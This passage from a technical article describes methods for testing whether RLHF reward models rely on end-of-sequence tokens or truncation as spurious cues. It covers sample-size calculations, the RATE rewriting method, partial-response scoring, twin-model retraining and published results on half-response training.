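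*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a control of this kind. It scores edited responses with a frozen reward model and compares the rankings with human labels. Agreement was 61.4% after removing frequent tokens and 56.7% after removing random ones. The paper warns that edited responses also lose length, context and coherence, so it bases its conclusion on the difference between the two edits rather than the difference between edited and complete responses.

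The engineer should also inspect the tokens that reach the reward model, because a chat template or tokenizer may silently restore the EOS token. If every prompt gets the same score with and without the token, this is a more likely explanation than a reward model whose scores don't depend on the token at all. The engineer also has to repeat the test for each reward model. Christian and colleagues found large differences even between reward models with similar training, and concluded that one can't be substituted for another.

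### How many prompts the test needs

The scores for one response prove little, so the engineer repeats the test on many prompts and averages the EOS effect. Because each difference compares two versions of the same text, variation in quality between prompts largely cancels. The number of prompts needed is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD / difference)²,

where SD is the standard deviation of the effect across prompts. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For an average effect of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1,

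n = (2.8 × 1 / 0.2)² = 14² = 196.

A difference of 0.2 is small but not negligible. Between two otherwise equal responses, it changes the predicted preference from 50% to 55%.

The number of prompts needed, about 196, grows quickly if the effect varies more. Scores without an EOS token can be erratic, and a standard deviation of 3 would require 1,764 prompts. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 takes 392 prompts if the EOS effects on complete and cut text vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, because their difference has twice the variance of either effect. Several responses to the same prompt don't count as separate prompts, since their effects are likely to be similar.

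Testing more prompts gives a more precise estimate of the average effect but doesn't reveal its cause. A reward model with an arbitrary value for the EOS token can show a highly significant effect.

### Changing the text by rewriting it

A program can't change length or completeness as cleanly as it can remove a token. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite responses so that one attribute changes and, ideally, nothing else. Rewriters tend to make other changes too, so RATE rewrites each response twice, first changing the attribute and then changing it back. It then compares the scores of the two rewrites, leaving out the original response.

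One of their tests measures whether a reward model's score for a film review depends on the review starting with a vowel, which should make no difference. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. The rewriter changed the opening but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

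Across the whole set of reviews, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos were added. Comparing the average scores of the two kinds of review gave an increasingly wrong answer as more typos were added, and so did using a single rewrite. Both rounds of rewriting for 25,000 reviews cost only about $60.

Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of averages gave. They suggest that length bias may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. This is a reason for caution about correlations like those of Singhal and colleagues, since longer responses may score higher because they are better. But Stiennon and colleagues also compared versions of the same text, by editing it to be shorter, and their reward model did favour length, though it was much older than the models Reber and colleagues tested.

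The result may also depend on how the rewriter changes length. It has to drop details to shorten a long response and can't recover them when it lengthens the text again, so the longer rewrite may contain more filler than the original. RATE would then measure the effect of filler on the reward, which is narrower than the effect of length.

RATE's proof assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the attribute's. Truncation violates the first assumption. Cutting a recipe removes its last steps, but to complete a cut recipe the rewriter has to invent them, and if it gets them wrong, the score may fall even though the text is now complete. RATE is therefore better suited to testing length than truncation, and testing the EOS token requires no rewriting.

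### Scoring partial responses

The four-version test cuts a response at one point, but an engineer can also cut it at many points and score the text up to each cut. With an EOS token after each partial text, the scores show how the reward model rates progressively longer texts marked as finished. Without the token, the scores are the model's intermediate values, which mean little in ordinary reward models.

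Nikulkov's TCRM, which trains these earlier values, gives clearer results. In one example, the prompt asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response had 10 in place of 8. TCRM's values dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered as correct numbers followed, whereas an ordinary reward model's values fluctuated throughout. Another response gave an eleventh number, and TCRM penalized it for continuing. This preference about where to stop is fair, because the prompt asked for ten numbers and a rater could count them.

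TCRM can't diagnose an existing reward model, however, because its added penalties produce a different one.

Qi and colleagues scored partial responses with DPO's implicit reward, which is defined at every token. The reward's agreement with the preference labels rose as they included more of each response, but it was already fairly high after the early part. Most of the agreement therefore came from text before the ending. EOS could still have a large effect in the minority of pairs where the endings differ.

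### Training twin reward models

Retraining can show whether a reward model learned from the comparisons to use endings. The engineer makes two copies of the comparisons, changes only the endings in one, and trains a reward model on each copy, with the same starting weights and the same data order.

One option is to equalise the endings by giving every response exactly one EOS token. This removes the cue, but training then doesn't determine how a missing token affects the score. The other option is to randomise the endings by adding an EOS token to every response, then removing it from half of them at random. In half of the pairs, only one response now has the token, and that response wins about half the time, so the loss is lowest when the token has no effect on the score. Randomising therefore teaches the reward model to ignore the token, provided that the score can be read at the same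 kind of position with or without it.

Neither change repairs a broken sentence or hides that a response is exactly as long as the cap. An engineer could cut both responses at the end of a sentence, but the raters judged the longer versions, so some of their labels might not fit the shortened ones.

Each twin then scores the held-out pairs twice, once with their original endings and once with equalised ones. In an invented example, the reward model trained on the original data is right 70% of the time with original endings and 68% with equalised ones, while its twin is right 69% of the time on both. The first model does better on the original pairs only because the same cue appears in both the training and test data. It does worse than its twin without the cue, which suggests that it learned to rely on endings at the expense of the text.

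A difference of 1 percentage point could also be chance. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with 3 to 10 random seeds, because the order of the data and the starting weights of the head affected the result. The engineer should therefore train several pairs of twin models, using the same seed for both models in a pair. Mixed pairs should be counted separately here too.

The last stage trains a policy against each twin, with the same cap and the same prompts. The engineer has to switch off any missing-EOS penalty because it would replace the scores being tested. Useful measures are the share of responses that hit the cap, response length, and which policy's responses raters prefer. This stage matters because scores on a fixed set of responses can't establish that a correction worked, as Lamparth and colleagues proved.

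Even these results can be misleading. If a learned penalty for truncation had been offsetting a length bias, removing the penalty could produce more responses that reach the length cap. Raters might then prefer the policy trained with the leak, even though the penalty never reflected their judgment.

Before trusting a negative result, the engineer can plant a leak to check that the method would detect it. DERAIL takes a similar approach, building tasks around a single known fault. Starting from equalised data, a program could remove one EOS token in 10% of the pairs, taking it from the rejected response 80% of the time. A reward model trained on this data should learn an EOS effect of up to about 1.39 points. If the four-version test doesn't detect this effect, the test isn't sensitive enough.

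### Published experiments with end tokens and truncated data

A limited literature search found no experiment that isolates the EOS token or stop reason and measures whether it leaks the label in a reward model trained on human comparisons. The closest published experiments address other questions.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) compares reward models trained with and without a special token at the end of every sample. The models with the token, which also produced their scores at that token, were clearly more accurate. The paper suggests two reasons. One or two extra words can reverse a statement's meaning, so it helps the model to know that the text has ended. Without the token, the model also has to produce a sensible score wherever the text might end.

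In each version, though, all samples ended the same way, so the token couldn't distinguish preferred from rejected responses. The gain shows that an end marker helps a reward model score the text, so removing it at test time could change the score even without a leak.

Qiu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their sentence-level reward model, which normally computes its scores at a special token after each sentence. A policy trained without these tokens won 45.96% of comparisons against one trained with them. Adjusted for response length, its win rate was 49.98%, practically a tie, so the tokens' apparent benefit may have come from a change in length.

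*Shallow Preference Signals* comes closer to a twin experiment. Qi and colleagues started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained reward models on only the first part of each response. The table shows the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench by how much of each response they trained on.

| Training data | Full | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
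| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Accuracy with half of each response was at least as high as with full responses on three datasets and 0.6 points lower on UltraFeedback. People wrote the responses in SHP, so the result isn't just a by-product of how language models generate text. In a separate test on four kinds of UltraFeedback labels, such as honesty and helpfulness, average accuracy was 88.0% with full responses, 88.3% with the first half and 70.5% with the first tenth.

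Accuracy changed more within some categories than in the totals, and in both directions. For RLHFlow, the gain from using half of each response came almost entirely from the reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. For Skywork, accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 77.7%, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2%. Formatting alone can identify the right answer in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, so the gains on reasoning may not mean that these models judge reasoning better.

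A reward model trained on half-responses, few of which end naturally, predicts preferences about as well as one trained on full responses, so endings aren't necessary for the usual accuracy on this benchmark. Reward models may still use endings when they are available, because endings can carry the same information as other cues. A leak in a small share of pairs would also hardly change these accuracies, particularly if the benchmark contains few truncated responses.

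Cutting the responses in half also preserves their relative length. Responses of 100 and 200 tokens become 50 and 100, so the longer one is still twice as long. The description of the method doesn't specify whether the program added an EOS token after each cut. If it did, every half-response was marked as finished. If it didn't, the reward models were trained on scores taken mid-sentence and then used to score complete responses.
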